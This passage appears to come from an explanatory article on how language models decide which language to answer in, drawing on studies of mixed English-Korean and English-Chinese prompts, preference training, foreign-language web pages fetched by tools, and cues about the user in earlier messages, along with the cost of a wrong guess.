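A developer who knows that all users want English can avoid the problem by naming the language. A general rule for inferring the user's language needs to be tested on each model, because the same wording can help one model and harm another.

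### Training on mixed-language prompts

Oh and colleagues had more success with training. They built 1,079 preference pairs from prompts that mixed English and Korean. OLMo itself generated both answers in each pair, and the chosen answer was in the matrix language while the rejected one was not. When the model never answered in the right language, the researchers told it which language to use, then left that instruction out of the training prompt.

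They used a version of DPO that omits the starting model's probabilities. With the same symbols as in the standard formula, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)])

In standard DPO, every pair starts with the same loss. Here the loss starts higher for pairs in which the model assigns more probability to the wrong-language answer, so training concentrates on those pairs from the beginning. A drawback is that differences in length also affect the loss, because longer answers usually have lower probabilities.

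The table shows the percentage of replies in the expected language before and after this training.

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar, Korean words | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Korean grammar, English words | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English grammar, Chinese words | 32.5 | 49.1 |
| Chinese grammar, English words | 97.4 | 95.9 |

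These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly smaller gains for English grammar, from 54.3% to 62.1% with Korean words and from 32.5% to 48.0% with Chinese words.

The largest gain was with Chinese words, although the training data contained no Chinese, so OLMo apparently learned something about mixed sentences in general. The training was also very brief, with at most 17 updates of 64 pairs each in a single pass through the data.

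Oh and colleagues conclude that the errors come from insufficient training on such prompts, not from a basic limit of the models. The gains support this, but about a third of replies to English questions with Korean words were still in the wrong language. Performance also fell for English instructions with a Korean text. The right language for those prompts depends on the task, and a model can't learn that from pairs that always reward the matrix language of a sentence.

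### Answers based on foreign web pages

Foreign text has much less influence on the language of the answer when it comes from a web page. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models a tool for fetching pages, then translated either the user's request or the page and left the other in English. The table shows the percentage of answers in English.

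| Models | Request in Chinese or Hindi | Request in Igbo or Swahili | Page in Chinese or Hindi | Page in Igbo or Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 54.5 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| Two larger open models | 8.8 | 23.7 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Four commercial models | 5.8 | 21.7 | 94.6 | 97.4 |

When the user wrote in English, the larger and commercial models almost always answered in English, whatever the language of the page. They usually matched the user's language when it wasn't English too, but they answered more than a fifth of Igbo and Swahili requests in English. The small models did so for most requests in those two languages. This may be partly because they often failed to understand requests in less common languages.

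A whole fetched page of Chinese seems to affect the reply less than a few Chinese nouns in the user's question. One likely reason is that the page reaches the model separately from the user's message, so the model can more easily treat it as source material. The requests in this study were also entirely in one language, so they gave a clearer signal than a mixed sentence.

The two results are not directly comparable, because the studies tested different models. Nawal and colleagues were studying safety, so their requests were harmful and some of the answers were refusals. Their system prompt was in English, which may have made English answers more likely.

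### Clues in earlier messages

A mixed-language question may not contain enough information for an assistant to choose the best language for the user. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the assistant should also consider earlier messages. They wrote artificial conversations in which users showed how well they knew a second language, for instance by asking for simpler explanations or misunderstanding an idiom. Each conversation ended with a question that mixed Korean and English or Chinese and English.

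The researchers expected the reply to follow the grammar of the first language when users had a limited or working knowledge of the second. They expected it to follow the grammar of the question only when users had native-level command of the second language. Oh and colleagues used a different rule, which depends on the question alone.

The two small models tested, EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5, based their replies mostly on the question and gave little weight to the user. When native English speakers with limited Korean asked questions with Korean grammar, EXAONE replied suitably only 2.0% of the time. When Korean speakers with limited English asked questions with English grammar, it did so 19.2% of the time. The results barely changed with the user's skill level.

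EXAONE 3.5 usually replied in English when the grammar was English, unlike Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in the tests by Oh and colleagues, so not all models prefer non-English replies. Many of the questions came from the same collection, but the earlier conversation may also have influenced the choice of language, since single questions have no such context.

It is less certain that the models' replies were wrong. Jang and colleagues asked 25 Korean–English bilinguals to choose suitable replies for each type of user, and 70.6% of their choices matched the researchers' rule. Agreement was 81.4% for users with limited skill in the second language. A person who struggles with English probably does want a Korean explanation, but the rule is debatable for more skilled users.

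These small models ignored useful context, while early Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have inferred too much from very little evidence. Jang and colleagues' proposed remedy, training models to infer a user's background, could make the second problem worse if the training data is carelessly chosen. A model can reasonably judge a user's English from a history of misunderstood idioms, but not from the tone of a single fluent message.

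### What a wrong guess costs

When a user writes in English, wrongly switching to Russian is a worse mistake than wrongly staying in English. The user can presumably read at least some English, so an English reply is usually usable even if they would have preferred Russian, but a Russian reply is useless if they can't read Russian. If the useless reply is nine times as bad as the less welcome one, switching makes sense only when the chance that the user wants Russian is above 90%. Traces of Russian in an English message can't justify that much confidence.

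Switching languages does the most harm when the user needs help urgently. The person who wrote that they felt like dying might have received good advice in Russian and been unable to read it. Most users could ask again in English, but someone in that state might close the conversation.

A model can guess a user's origin correctly and still reply in the wrong language. Many of the students in Curaçao and Aruba used English with AI although they spoke a Creole at home. Replying to such users in their first language overrides their choice of English and can suggest that their English sounded foreign.

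If models guess a user's language from traces of translation in the prompt, their wrong guesses will mostly affect people who write English as a second language, including many who chose English deliberately. When a prompt suggests that the user would prefer Russian, an assistant can answer in English and offer to continue in Russian, so a wrong guess only gives the user one extra sentence to read.
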